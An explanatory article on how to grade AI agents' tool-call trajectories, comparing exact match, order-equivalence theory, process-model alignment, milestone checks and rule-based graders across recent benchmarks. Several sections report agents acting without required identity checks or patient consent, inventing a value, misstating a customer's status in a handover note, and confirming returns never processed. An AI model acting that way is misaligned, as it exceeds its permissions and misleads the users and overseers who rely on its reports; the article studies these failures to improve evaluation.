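| Kimi K2 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7 | 83.4 | 15.5 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 13.5 | 24.6 | 58.3 | 57.3 |

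Indirect wording hurt every model, and much more than dependencies between calls did. GPT-5 mini still included 58.9 percent of the reference tools on the hard tasks but rarely found exactly the right set.

It also gave the right answer on 38.0 percent of those tasks, although its tools matched on only 15.5 percent. At least 59 percent of its correct answers therefore came from runs that failed the exact match, even if every run with matching tools ended in a correct answer. We can't tell from the two scores why those runs failed the match. In some, the agent may have made an unnecessary extra call or found another way to get the information. In others, it may have answered from memory, which He and colleagues mention as a reason not to rely on final answers alone.

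He and colleagues describe redundant calls as a common failure. Asked about the airport in Zurich, for example, a model also requested a list of every airport code in the world. That wastes time and money, but the user still gets the right answer. The reference runs also contain useless calls. In one that they print, a search for hotel reviews returned only an error, but an agent still has to call that tool to get an exact match.

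Exact match fell as tasks needed more tools, with the steepest drop between three and five. He et al. conclude that the main bottleneck is the step from short to medium-length tasks. But part of the drop comes from the metric. If an agent chooses each tool correctly 95 percent of the time, it gets all of them right in 86 percent of tasks with three tools, 77 percent with five and 70 percent with seven. The larger drop is again between three and five tools, even though the agent's accuracy on each choice stays the same. The curves would have to bend more sharply than this to show a bottleneck.

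### Whether to grade the order at all

Anthropic advises against checking for a particular sequence of tool calls. It has found such tests too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. It says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

Expert reviews of real runs support the complaint about brittleness. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 graded tasks from four families of benchmarks, including the Berkeley leaderboard and τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5 percent). One cause was "trajectory lock-in", where a grader penalises an agent for taking a different route from the reference. The 18.5 percent also includes disagreements caused by wrong reference answers and errors by model judges, so it isn't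 the error rate of sequence matching.

The reviewers may not have been neutral. Vaghasiya and colleagues call them independent and report that the review took 89 hours. *Forethought* (2026), which presents a method for building agents, describes what looks like the same review, with three experts and about 89 hours, but explicitly doesn't claim that the experts were independent of the system's development.

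Its standard for overturning a fail is fairly strict, however. The run must have reached the right state by another valid path, differed only in formatting, or done setup that the reference left out. If the agent did something unrequested with real side effects, the fail stands, even when the user ends up with a similar result. By that standard B should pass and D should fail, the opposite of their results under in-order match.

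The same Anthropic guide does check part of the path in one example. Its sample grader for a refund task, which is almost the same as the invented shop's task, requires the agent to call a tool that verifies the customer's identity, one that processes a refund of at most $100 and one that sends a confirmation. The list doesn't specify an order, so C would pass that part of the grader.

LangChain recommends its strict mode when an agent must follow a fixed procedure, such as looking up a policy before authorising an action. An airline or a bank could reasonably fail an agent that authorised the action before checking the policy, even if the policy allowed it.

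Strict matching still requires more than that, because it fixes the position of every call. In the shop, V has to come before R, and the confirmation, M, should come after R. Four orders of V, O, R and M satisfy both conditions, but an exact match accepts only one of them. If the concern is that agents refund strangers, the grader can test only whether the identity check came before any return, which would fail C and pass B.

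## When two trajectories count as the same

An evaluation that passes B and fails C counts B as equivalent to the reference run, even though B's calls come in a different order. That is right for a shop that wants its returns policy followed, but it could be wrong for other purposes. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares agents to find signs of distillation, where one model has learned from another's output. Wording matters for this purpose, so the paper compares how agents phrase their replies as well as which tools they choose and in what order. Two correct refunds with different messages would not fully match.

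Zhuang, Liu and colleagues' *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) needs a much looser comparison. Its method shortens an agent's history by reusing decisions from earlier runs with the same structure. To find such runs, it replaces both `C:\data\a.xlsx` and `/home/user/b.xlsx` with the same workbook-path placeholder. A grader that made this substitution would pass an agent that edited the wrong workbook.

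### Six relations between runs

This table lists the relations roughly from strict to loose. It compares the five returns with the reference run, V O R M, assuming that the shop logs each call in E's script.

| Relation | What has to match | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | Every message, call and result, word for word | no | no | no | no | no |
| Same calls | The calls in order, after normalising names and values | yes | no | no | no | yes |
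| Same up to reordering | The calls, apart from the order of independent ones | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Same state changes | The sequence of states the environment goes through | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same final state | The state at the end | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same result for the user | What the customer receives and learns | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first three relations run from strictest to loosest. Runs with the same text make the same calls, and runs with the same calls are also the same up to reordering. If the tools are deterministic and both runs start from the same state, the third relation also implies the same final state, because swapping independent calls never changes the result.

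Two trajectories can reach the same final state through different state changes. An agent that returns items from two separate orders can process either return first, and the database's intermediate state depends on which comes first.

Runs that make the same state changes also end in the same state, but this relation ignores reads. C therefore counts as the same as the reference run, and so would a run that never checked the customer's identity. Reads can also show whether an agent succeeded by luck. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) presents three runs of an email task that all star the right thread. The reference run first opens two similar threads to rule them out. The agent UI-TARS searches once and stars the thread without opening anything.

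Neither of the last two relations implies the other. The agent that gave a traveller the wrong departure time left a correct booking in the database, so the result for the user was wrong even though the final state was right. A customer may not care whether a refund arrives as one payment or two, but the records differ.

Comparing trajectories depends on careful normalising. *TraceCompiler* (2026), which turns past runs into reusable workflows, first maps tool names to a common vocabulary because the same operation appears under different names in the logs. If this mapping merges a read and a write on the same resource, it can erase the tool-call argument that shows one call depended on another.

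Some designers avoid choosing a single relation. *EnvFactory* (2026) trains agents with a reward that mixes two of them:

R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj measures how well the calls match a reference, R_state measures whether the final database matches, and P_length penalises long runs. A valid run that makes its reads in an unusual order loses only part of the reward. That may be good enough for training, but deciding whether a single run passes still requires a cut-off.

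### Swapping independent calls

The third relation is closest to what the shop wants, and its theory is well developed. Antoni Mazurkiewicz introduced it in the 1970s to describe concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once and the order of their steps is partly accidental.

The theory starts from a list of which actions depend on each other. By the definition in *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025), two neighbouring actions may swap places if they are not on the list. A Mazurkiewicz trace is the set of all sequences that such swaps turn into one another. (The name is unfortunate here, because "trace" usually means the log of one run.)

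For an agent's calls, T(s, a) again stands for the new state and the observation that call a produces in state s. Running a before b, and then b before a, gives

T(s, a) = (s₁, o_a), T(s₁, b) = (s₂, o_b)

T(s, b) = (s₁′, o_b′), T(s₁′, a) = (s₂′, o_a′)

The calls are independent in state s if both orders lead to the same state (s₂ = s₂′) and each call returns the same result in both orders (o_a = o_a′ and o_b = o_b′).

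The results have to match because agents act on what they read. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a case in which two agents worked on the same computing cluster. One had to repair services that were running a faulty software image, and the other had to make a test copy of one of those services, using whatever image it found there. The second agent read the image before the first had repaired the service, so the copy got the faulty image. The first agent had listed the services before the copy existed, so it didn't repair the copy. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the good image. Lyu and colleagues therefore count a concurrent run as correct only if the final state and what each agent saw both match a run in which the agents worked one after the other, in some order.

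Testing every pair of calls in every state is impractical, so most systems use a simpler test. Each tool comes with a list of what it reads and writes, and two calls conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) builds a graph of these conflicts for the steps of a company's workflows, and allows steps with no path between them to run in any order or at the same time. The test is conservative, so it can report a conflict between calls whose order makes no difference, such as two calls that set the same field to the same value.

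In the invented shop, V reads the customer's record and O reads the order, so V and O are independent. O and R depend on each other, because R changes the order that O reads. R and M should count as dependent as well, since a confirmation makes no sense before the return.

V and R are the difficult pair. V only reads the customer's record, R changes the order, and the software doesn't enforce the shop's rule. The calls therefore pass the test for independence. If they count as independent, two swaps turn C into the reference run:

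O R V M → O V R M → V O R M

The data alone would make an agent that refunds first and checks later equivalent to one that does it properly. Someone has to declare V and R dependent because the policy says so. The calls then have this partial order, in which only V and O are free to trade places:

```
V ──┐
    ├──→ R ──→ M
O ──┘
```

A standard result makes equivalence easy to check. Two runs are equivalent exactly when they contain the same calls the same number of times, and every dependent pair appears in the same order once all other calls are deleted:

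| Dependent pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and R | V R | V R | R V |
| O and R | O R | O R | O R |
| R and M | R M | R M | R M |

B matches A in every row, and swapping V and O once turns one into the other. C doesn't match A in the first row, so no series of allowed swaps can turn it into A.

*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) calls a property "trace closed" if, whenever it holds for one run, it also holds for every equivalent run. Graders should be trace closed too. Exact match isn't, because it passes A but fails B, which is equivalent.

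Equivalence to one correct run is still too strict a standard for grading. V R O M obeys the shop's rule, but it isn't equivalent to A, because O's output now shows the order as already returned. A run with one extra harmless read isn't equivalent either, because equivalent runs must contain the same calls. Grading by equivalence avoids failing a correct run over differences in order that don't matter, but it can still fail a run that solves the task in a different valid way.

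### Independence depends on the state and on hidden effects

Suppose a customer has a $100 gift card and the shop replies only "accepted" or "declined". Purchases of $60 and $30 are both accepted in either order. With purchases of $60 and $50, whichever comes first is accepted and the other is declined. So whether calls to the same two tools are independent can depend on the amounts.

*DissProve* (2026), a tool for verifying distributed protocols, defines independence relative to a state. Two operations that conflict in general are independent in a particular state if they act there on different components that share no memory. Similarly, two returns on different orders have the same result in either sequence, while two changes to the same order may not.

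A list of dependent tools is therefore only an approximation. *ParaAgent* (2026) has a model judge each pair of tools from their names, descriptions and required arguments. A dependency is hard if the later tool needs a value that only the earlier one can supply, or needs something that the earlier one created or changed. It is soft if the tools merely tend to appear in a certain order. By these definitions, the dependency between verifying a customer and processing a return would probably count as soft, since the return works without the verification. That classification is sensible for running tools in parallel, but a grader that used it would pass C.

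Declarations can also be incomplete. A return might send an automatic notice or use up a limited number of requests. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents search whole code repositories, so nobody can list in advance what they depend on. With a shell, an agent can read or change almost anything on the computer. It is safe to assume that an undeclared call conflicts with every other call, but this rules out all swaps, so two trajectories count as the same only if they make the same calls in the same order.

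In some environments, the effects of actions can be made more explicit. On a system that offered only a shell, CoAgent gradually built a library of 25 tools with declared effects and ways to undo them. The agents then passed 63 of 71 tasks, up from 45. This shows that useful declarations are possible, but not that these were complete enough for grading.

### Retries, undone actions and scripts

Suppose an agent calls the return tool, gets a timeout, and calls it again. Whether this trajectory counts as the same as one with a single call depends on the tool. Lyu and colleagues distinguish overwriting a value, which is harmless to repeat, from creating an entry, which produces a second one if repeated. The second call changes nothing if the return tool only sets the order's status, but the customer may get the money twice if the tool issues a refund each time.

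Researchers treat repeated calls differently because they use the log for different purposes. *TraceCompiler* compares the arguments. If they vary until a call succeeds, only the last call counts. If each call has a different argument for a good reason, such as one search per song, all of them count. Zhuang and colleagues record every retry as a separate event, but later drop the redundant branches from the history given to the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) is stricter about writes and treats a run as unsafe if it repeats a write that can't be repeated harmlessly.

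Undone actions cause similar trouble. Mazurkiewicz's theory permits only swaps, which can't remove R′ U from run D. An evaluator could add a rule that deletes a write followed by its exact inverse. D would then reduce to the reference run, but only if U restored everything. U can't recall an email that the customer has already read, or erase the period when the record was wrong, during which another employee might have acted on it.

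If the log for run E holds only the script, comparing it with another agent's script means deciding whether two programs are equivalent, which is undecidable in general. Recording the calls the script makes avoids this problem for one run. But those calls don't show what the script would do with the next customer's order, which matters if the shop plans to keep using the script.

### Why "similar enough" is not a kind of sameness

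Many graders use a similarity score and a cut-off instead of equivalence. If two runs count as the same when they differ by at most one swap of neighbouring calls, run B can count as the same as both run A and run C even though A and C count as different.

With consistent normalising, all six relations in the table are transitive, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. This is why they sort runs into separate groups, which a similarity cut-off doesn't do.

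Similarity scores from embedding models can also reflect the objects in a task more than the procedure. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, used descriptions of household tasks to search 336 agent runs for ones that followed the same type of procedure, such as heating something and putting it somewhere. When the matching run could involve any object, the best model ranked a correct one first for 75.4 percent of the descriptions. When both the object and the place to put it had to differ from those in the description, this fell to 11.0 percent, below the 14.1 percent expected by chance.

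A grader based on such scores could fail a correct run with unusual wording and pass one that returned the wrong item.

### Inferring the order from many runs

An evaluator could try to learn dependencies from successful runs instead of declaring them by hand. If some successful agents verify the customer first and others look at the order first, neither step needs the other. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called BPOP. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent sets up a cloud server. After creating a private network, the agent can create a switch and a security group in either order. It can set the group's rules only after creating the group, and it needs both the switch and the rules before it can start the server.

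BPOP looks for a partial order that makes the observed runs likely:

1. It gives each action several numerical coordinates. Action a must come before action b if a has the higher value in every coordinate. If each is higher in some of them, the two are free to come in either order.
2. At each step of a run, some actions have all their prerequisites behind them. BPOP assumes that the agent usually picks one of these, and favours those that unlock the most later work. A small probability of picking any remaining action allows for errors in the logs.
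3. A sampling algorithm tries many sets of coordinates and favours those that explain the runs well. By default, BPOP keeps a dependency if it appears in at least about a third of the samples.

The assumption in the second step avoids counting every sequence that fits a partial order. It isn't meant to describe realistically how agents choose. Counting every sequence quickly becomes impractical. Li and colleagues estimate that a rival method that does so would need more than 1,000 hours on a 22-step workflow.

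The method only works if the runs vary enough. If every agent in the sample happens to verify the customer before opening the order, the method may infer that this order of steps is necessary and reject B. Li and colleagues measure this variation as the share of truly free pairs that appear in both orders in the data. They score the result with F1, which is 1 if BPOP finds every real dependency and adds no false ones. On six cloud tasks, using a mixture of real and artificial agent runs, F1 was 0.41 when 80 percent of the free pairs appeared in both orders and 0.87 when 90 percent did.

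Li and colleagues built BPOP to run workflows faster. They prefer to include too many dependencies rather than too few, because an unnecessary one only prevents some steps from running in parallel. In grading, however, each unnecessary dependency can make the grader fail correct runs. Even with every free pair observed in both orders, only 85 percent of the successful runs fitted the inferred order, so a grader based on it would have failed the other 15 percent.

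BPOP has a more basic limitation, which the shop's rule illustrates. It learns from successful runs, and C is successful by any measure based only on the order record. If the data contain enough runs like C, V appears both before and after R, and BPOP won't require the identity check to come first. More data wouldn't help, because the software allows the check to come later.

### Checking a run against a process model

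Once an evaluator has a partial order, they can measure how far a run departs from it with conformance checking. This is an established method from process mining, the study of business processes through their logs. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes it as comparing logged runs with a model of the intended process and locating the deviations. The main techniques are checking the log against a list of rules, replaying it step by step on the model, and computing an alignment between the two.

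Alignments are the state of the art, according to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026). An alignment pairs the run with whichever permitted sequence fits it best. A step may match, appear only in the run, or appear only in the model. With the shop's partial order as the model, A and B fit perfectly, while C and D need two unmatched steps each:

```
Run C:   O   –   R   V   M
Model:   O   V   R   –   M

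Run D:   V   O   R′  U   R   M
Model:   V   O   –   –   R   M
```

The alignment corrects the error that gave B an edit distance of 2 from the reference run. With equal penalties, it still can't distinguish the broken rule in C from the corrected mistake in D. An evaluator can choose other penalties, such as 10 for a required step that is missing from its place and 1 for an extra step. C then scores 11 and D scores 2. These penalties depend on someone's judgement about what matters, but they make that judgement explicit.

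Researchers have so far used process mining on agents mostly to discover how they behave. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) and *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) both treat agent runs as event logs and build a workflow graph from them, which helps developers see where the runs diverge. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) uses alignments, but to reward a language model during training when its reasoning steps follow a reference.

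A good fit also means little if the model permits almost any sequence. Li and colleagues compared BPOP with the Inductive Miner, a standard process-mining method. The Inductive Miner's models fitted every observed run because they treated many actions as freely reorderable, but their F1 scores were low.

### Labelling steps by what they accomplish

All of these methods require a rule for when two steps count as the same. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026), which two of the BPOP researchers worked on, identifies steps by function. It defines an action by its immediate goal, its main output, the change of state it makes and its preconditions, regardless of the tool's name or the agent's wording. If an agent says in one message that a product is available in blue and asks whether to make the change, that message contains two actions, presenting the options and asking for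 a decision.

They developed 24 labels from customer-service runs in the τ³-bench shop. Then two separate sessions of the same model, Claude Opus 5, labelled 32 runs that had not been used in development. The sessions produced 499 and 491 labelled actions, and 486 matched in both position and label. The overlap is

2 × 486 / (499 + 491) = 0.982

This looks like strong evidence that the labels are right, but further checks by Li and colleagues show why it isn't:

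| What has to match | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Position and label | 0.982 |
| Position, label and the cited evidence | 0.798 |
| Position only, with all labels merged into one | 0.986 |

The sessions also often cited different customer messages and tool results as support for the same action. This isn't always an error, because different evidence can support the same label. Merging all 24 labels into one (last row) removes all the information in them, yet agreement rises slightly. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the distinctions between labels are useful.

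Agreement between two sessions of one model can't show that the labels are correct, because both sessions can share a misunderstanding. No human labelled the runs for comparison, and the model saw only the first 110 characters of each tool argument and result. For the tool calls, a simple rule that translates tool names into labels reproduced the model's labels almost exactly, with an overlap of 0.997. All the disagreements between the sessions concerned messages.

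The labels would be a poor way to grade runs in the invented shop. A change's label doesn't depend on what is changed, so returning the wrong item would presumably get the same label as returning the right one. One label also covers both asking the customer for a missing detail and asking for permission to go ahead, so a match on that label doesn't establish that the customer agreed to anything. The scheme is better suited to searching for and counting procedures across many runs, which is what Li and colleagues designed it for.

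### Asking a model whether two outcomes match

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses the loosest relations in the table to estimate how likely a run is to have succeeded when nobody can grade it. The agent does the task once with as little randomness as possible and three more times with some randomness. A small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, compares the first run with each of the others. The confidence score is the share it judges equivalent to the first, so two matches out of three give 0.67.

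The judge sees both transcripts, but not the hidden task instructions or the official grade. Bouchard and Chauhan tell it to compare net effects:

- Different questions to the customer, extra reads, retries and a different order of calls don't matter.
- A write that the agent later reverses counts only by its end result.
- Every part of the task must reach the same outcome, and any answers must agree on the relevant facts.
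- If neither run resolves the request, both must end the same way, for example by refusing for the same stated reason.

Under these instructions, all five returns are equivalent, including C and D. That is reasonable because Bouchard and Chauhan want to know whether the agent keeps reaching the same outcome, not whether it obeyed the policy.

The judge was validated on 1,365 pairs of runs from the airline and retail tasks. A pair counted as equivalent if both runs reached the benchmark's target database, and as not equivalent if only one did. When the judge called a pair equivalent, it was right 88 percent of the time, and it found 93 percent of the equivalent pairs. A larger model from the same family gave the same verdict on 91 percent of the airline pairs.

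The test left out every pair in which neither run reached the target, because the database check can't show whether two wrong results are the same. Across the airline, retail and telecom tasks, both runs failed in 46 percent of the pairs, and the judge rated 40 percent of those equivalent. The test also covered only changes to the database, so it doesn't show how well the judge compares what the agents told the customer.

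The score predicted success very unevenly. Bouchard and Chauhan measure how often it ranks a successful run above a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. For one model on the airline tasks, the result was 0.868, though this estimate is rough because only 13 of the 50 runs failed. For GPT-4o mini on the telecom tasks, it was 0.342, worse than chance. That model succeeded on only 11 percent of those tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with failures, and an agent that makes the same mistake in all four runs gets a perfect score. Comparing only the types of action the agent used, without any judge, often predicted success about as well.

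## Rules and checkpoints for the path an agent takes

The shop can grade the five returns without comparing them with a reference run. It can write down what it requires of any run and leave the rest to the agent. A specification for the return could look like this:

- Required effects: the agent verifies the customer (V), returns the right item (R) and sends a confirmation (M).
- Forbidden event: no return of any other item.
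- Order: no R before V, and no M before R.

The specification doesn't mention O, because the shop doesn't care when or how often the agent looks at the order. Applied to the five runs, it gives these results:

| Check | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, R and M all occur | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No return of any other item | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No R before V | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
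| No M before R | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Verdict | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

E passes only if the shop logs the calls inside the script.

As a formula, let cᵢ be 1 if required effect i occurs, fⱼ be 1 if forbidden event j occurs, and oₖ be 1 if ordering k holds. Then

g(x) = c₁ × c₂ × … × (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × o₁ × o₂ × …

An ordering rule needs precise wording. A grader that only looks for a V followed by an R would pass the run R V R M, in which the agent sends the refund, verifies the customer, and then calls the return tool again. The rule "No R before V" rejects this run because it applies to every return, including the first. The rule should also require that V succeeded and concerned the same customer, or an agent could verify one person and refund another.

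Failing D is a choice. A shop that minds only lasting mistakes could drop the rule about other items, and D would pass.

### Milestones and minefields

An earlier form of this grader comes from Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*. Their benchmark has 1,032 scenarios in which an agent handles things like contacts, messages and device settings for a simulated user. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the cellular service is off. The run should reach four milestones:

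1. The settings database shows that the cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

Each milestone has a measure, from 0 to 1, of how well a turn of the run matches it. The grader takes the highest average match across all assignments of turns to milestones that follow the required order.

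A minefield is an event that must not happen. If any part of the run matches one, the whole run scores 0. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks that an agent can't complete with the tools it has. In one of these, the agent has to work out a time difference but can't find out the current time. GPT-4 made up a time, called the tool that calculates differences, and scored 0.

Milestones 1 and 4 describe the state of the phone, so the agent can reach them in any way. Milestone 2 names a tool because a search changes nothing in the database, so the grader can recognise it only from the call. An agent that found the number with a different tool would miss the milestone, unless the milestone listed that tool too.

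### How DynamicMCPBench scores a run

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, let the specification list several tools for the same effect. They generate tasks automatically from servers that use the Model Context Protocol. One agent pursues a goal on the live servers, and a model from a different family turns its successful run into a specification. The grader then checks other agents' runs like this:

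1. For each required tool effect, the agent must have called at least one tool from a set of interchangeable ones. The arguments must meet any constraint in the specification, such as a period of one year.
2. Each required value must appear in a tool result or in the final message.
3. No forbidden event may occur, such as a destructive write.
4. If one effect depends on another, the two must occur in that order. Everything else can come in any order, and extra calls don't count against the agent.

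In one task, the user asks for the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and a year of price history for Apple, Microsoft and Google, to compare their financial health and recent performance. The specification accepts either `download` or `get_price_history` for the price history, and it has no forbidden events or required order.

However, the specification also requires yearly balance sheets and income statements, which the original agent fetched but the user didn't list. An agent might infer them from the words "financial health", but one that fetched exactly what the user listed would fail. The specification also checks the final message for words such as "balance sheet", which seems to conflict with the claim by Kamiński and colleagues that they never grade the final answer.

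This scoring gives the agent freedom mainly in the order of its calls. Of the 4,651 tool-effect checkpoints in the collection, only 721 (15.5 percent) accept more than one tool. Ordering constraints are rare, so in most tasks the grader would miss a mistake like the one in run C. Since 88 percent of the tasks only read data, the grader usually has no changed state to inspect and has to rely on the calls.

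The benchmark also limits the agent to calls that resemble those in the original run. Live servers' answers change constantly, so the evaluation harness answers calls from recordings of that run and returns an error if no recorded call is similar. In the stock task, the original agent got its prices from `download`. An agent that chose `get_price_history` would apparently get an error, although the specification lists that tool as equally good.

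Human annotators reviewed the verdicts on one model's runs:

| | Human would pass | Human would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 488 | 26 |
| Grader failed | 230 | 231 |

So the grader's passes are reliable, but about half of its fails are false. Incomplete lists of tools may explain only part of this. When Kamiński and colleagues had four model judges review a sample of failed tool-effect checkpoints, the judges overturned only about 5 percent. But the judges saw only the agent's successful calls, so they couldn't credit a route that the recordings didn't cover.

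The 24 models in the study solved between 7 and 51 percent of 750 tasks, where a task counted as solved only if all three attempts passed. These scores are best read as lower bounds because some successful attempts were wrongly marked as failures. The annotators checked only one model for these errors, so we don't know whether they also affect the ranking.

### Correct endings that hide broken rules

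Agents quite often break rules in runs that end well, which is the reason to check the path as well as the outcome. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an advocate helps a patient to get care. In one, the patient needs a new walker, so the agent has to find out which insurance plan pays, get a prescription and place an order with a supplier.

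A program checks each action as the agent takes it. The agent must have any permission the action requires, every fact it uses must come from a source it has confirmed, and the case must not prohibit the action. Each required outcome can have several acceptable end states. Before a case enters the benchmark, software confirms that at least one route reaches all the required outcomes without breaking a rule.

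Fourteen models made 1,974 runs, of which 921 reached every required outcome. The agent broke a rule in 254 of those 921 runs (28 percent). It acted without a required permission in 164 runs, acted or wrote something without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88, with some runs counted in more than one category. The missing permission was usually the patient's consent. An agent that sends medical records to a clinic before asking the patient makes the same mistake as in run C, and it can't take the records back.

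These five models reached the outcomes most often:

| Model | Reached all outcomes | Also broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% |

Opus 5 leads Grok 4.6 on outcomes alone, but not when the score also takes rules into account. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost level on outcomes but about 13 points apart on the stricter score. With only 47 cases, though, the confidence intervals are typically about 22 points wide, and Vasudevan and colleagues don't rank the top models.

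The 28 percent probably underestimates how often agents misbehaved in successful runs, because the grade leaves out another 134 rules that require someone to judge the conversation. The grade also depends on a language model to translate the agent's free-text requests into operations, and that translation may be inexact even though the program's checks are exact.

Cao and colleagues include rules that need judgement. Their procedure-aware evaluation looks at a run along four axes:

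- Utility is whether the agent completed the task.
- Efficiency covers time, cost and unnecessary calls.
- Interaction quality covers how well the agent served the user, including whether it respected the user's wishes and answered their questions.
- Procedural integrity is whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to do and reported data accurately.

A run passes their stricter test only if the agent completed the task and met six conditions, the four parts of procedural integrity and the two examples under interaction quality. By this test, 27 to 78 percent of successes on τ-bench involved a violation. On the retail tasks, the test lowered the success rate of Mistral-Large-3 from 68 to 16 percent and that of Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61 to 27 percent, which reversed their ranking.

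GPT-5 judged whether each run met the six conditions. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 successful airline runs in which GPT-5 had flagged a violation, and confirmed between 93.8 and 95.2 percent of them, depending on the model. Few of these flags were therefore wrong, but the review did not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed.

In one of these runs, a customer complaining about a delayed flight says she is a Gold member. The agent looks up her record, which lists her as a regular member. It then transfers her to a human colleague, with a note describing her as a Gold member. The database hasn't changed, so the run gets full marks, but the colleague could easily give her compensation that she isn't entitled to. A list of forbidden events would catch this only if its author had thought of false statements in transfer notes.

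### Which violations matter

Most of the violations behind a high violation rate can be minor. In one of Kimi's violations, the agent said that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that the cabin can be upgraded. In one of Mistral's, the agent charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to pay $69. Either violation is enough to fail a run under the six conditions, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for how serious a violation is.

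*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then check runs against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 (83 percent) broke at least one rule.

Of the 723 violations counted across all of Claude's runs, 449 were cases in which the agent sent text and made a tool call in the same message. The airline's instructions forbid this, but it is much less serious than an unsafe refund. In other cases, the agent added two prices without using the calculator tool, or broke a rule against subjective comments by telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense".

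OpenAI's o4-mini never sent text together with a call. It averaged 80.6 out of 100 for following workflow rules, compared with 59.2 for Claude. Yet it was the only one of the three models tested that skipped required authentication, changing customers' accounts seven times without checking who they were. A shop that chose its agent by workflow score would therefore pick the only model that made the mistake in run C.

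AgentPex can also penalise the same mistake twice, because the extraction may put one instruction under two headings. It also checks agents against a plan predicted by a language model, not just the written rules. One agent was marked down for skipping a step in that plan, which was to reload a customer's reservations after cancelling two of them. Sharma and colleagues defend the step because a cancellation can fail silently, but using a predicted plan brings back the problem of prescribing a path.

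A better approach is to sort the rules in advance by the consequences of breaking them. The grader can then fail any run in which the agent refunds an unverified customer, and separately report how often the agent broke minor rules.

### What prefix executability adds

The check by Rezaeian and colleagues of whether each call could execute needs no list of rules beyond the tools' own requirements. A prefix is the part of a run up to some call, and it is executable if every call in it worked. Three measures follow from this:

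- First-error depth is the position of the first invalid call.
- The trajectory executability rate, q, is the share of runs with no invalid call.
- The recovery rate, r, is the share of successes among runs that had an invalid call.

If s is the success rate of the runs without an invalid call, then

P(success) = q × s + (1 − q) × r

In one experiment, Llama 4 Maverick attempted 200 function-calling tasks while following a plan that nobody had checked. Only 10 runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded. The overall success rate was 74 percent, but 93 percent of the successful runs included at least one invalid call. The success rate alone can't distinguish this agent from one that succeeds just as often without invalid calls. The difference matters if invalid calls cost money or a person has to deal with them.

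Many invalid calls are harmless, though, and trying something and reading the error is often a sensible way to work. Rezaeian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to delete a contact by giving a phone number where the tool requires an ID. The tool rejects the call and nothing changes. The agent then looks up the ID and deletes the right contact. In the text-message example of Lu and colleagues, the agent discovers that the cellular service is off when its first attempt to send fails.

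A run can also be fully executable and still be unsafe. Run C passes this check because the shop's software accepts a return from an unverified customer. On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, GPT-5.4 in a standard agent harness made no invalid calls in 95 percent of its runs, but none of the four setups tested with that model succeeded on more than 51 percent of the tasks. Most of the failures there had causes other than invalid calls.

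### Partial credit can reverse a ranking

Giving partial credit for completed checkpoints distinguishes an agent that only forgets the confirmation email from one that does nothing, whereas a plain pass or fail scores them the same. But partial credit requires weighting the checkpoints, and the choice of weights can determine which agent scores highest.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 returns. Agent P completes 60 and does nothing in the other 40. Agent Q completes 30. In the other 70, it verifies the customer and sends the confirmation but never returns the item. Counting only the three required effects, the average scores are:

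| Weights for V, R and M | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

If the return has weight w, Q's score is 1 − 0.7w, so Q leads when w is below about 0.57. The runs don't determine what w should be. Most shops would prefer P, because Q told 70 customers that it had processed a return when it hadn't. The rule "no M before R" gives those 70 runs a score of zero, which lowers Q's score to 0.30.

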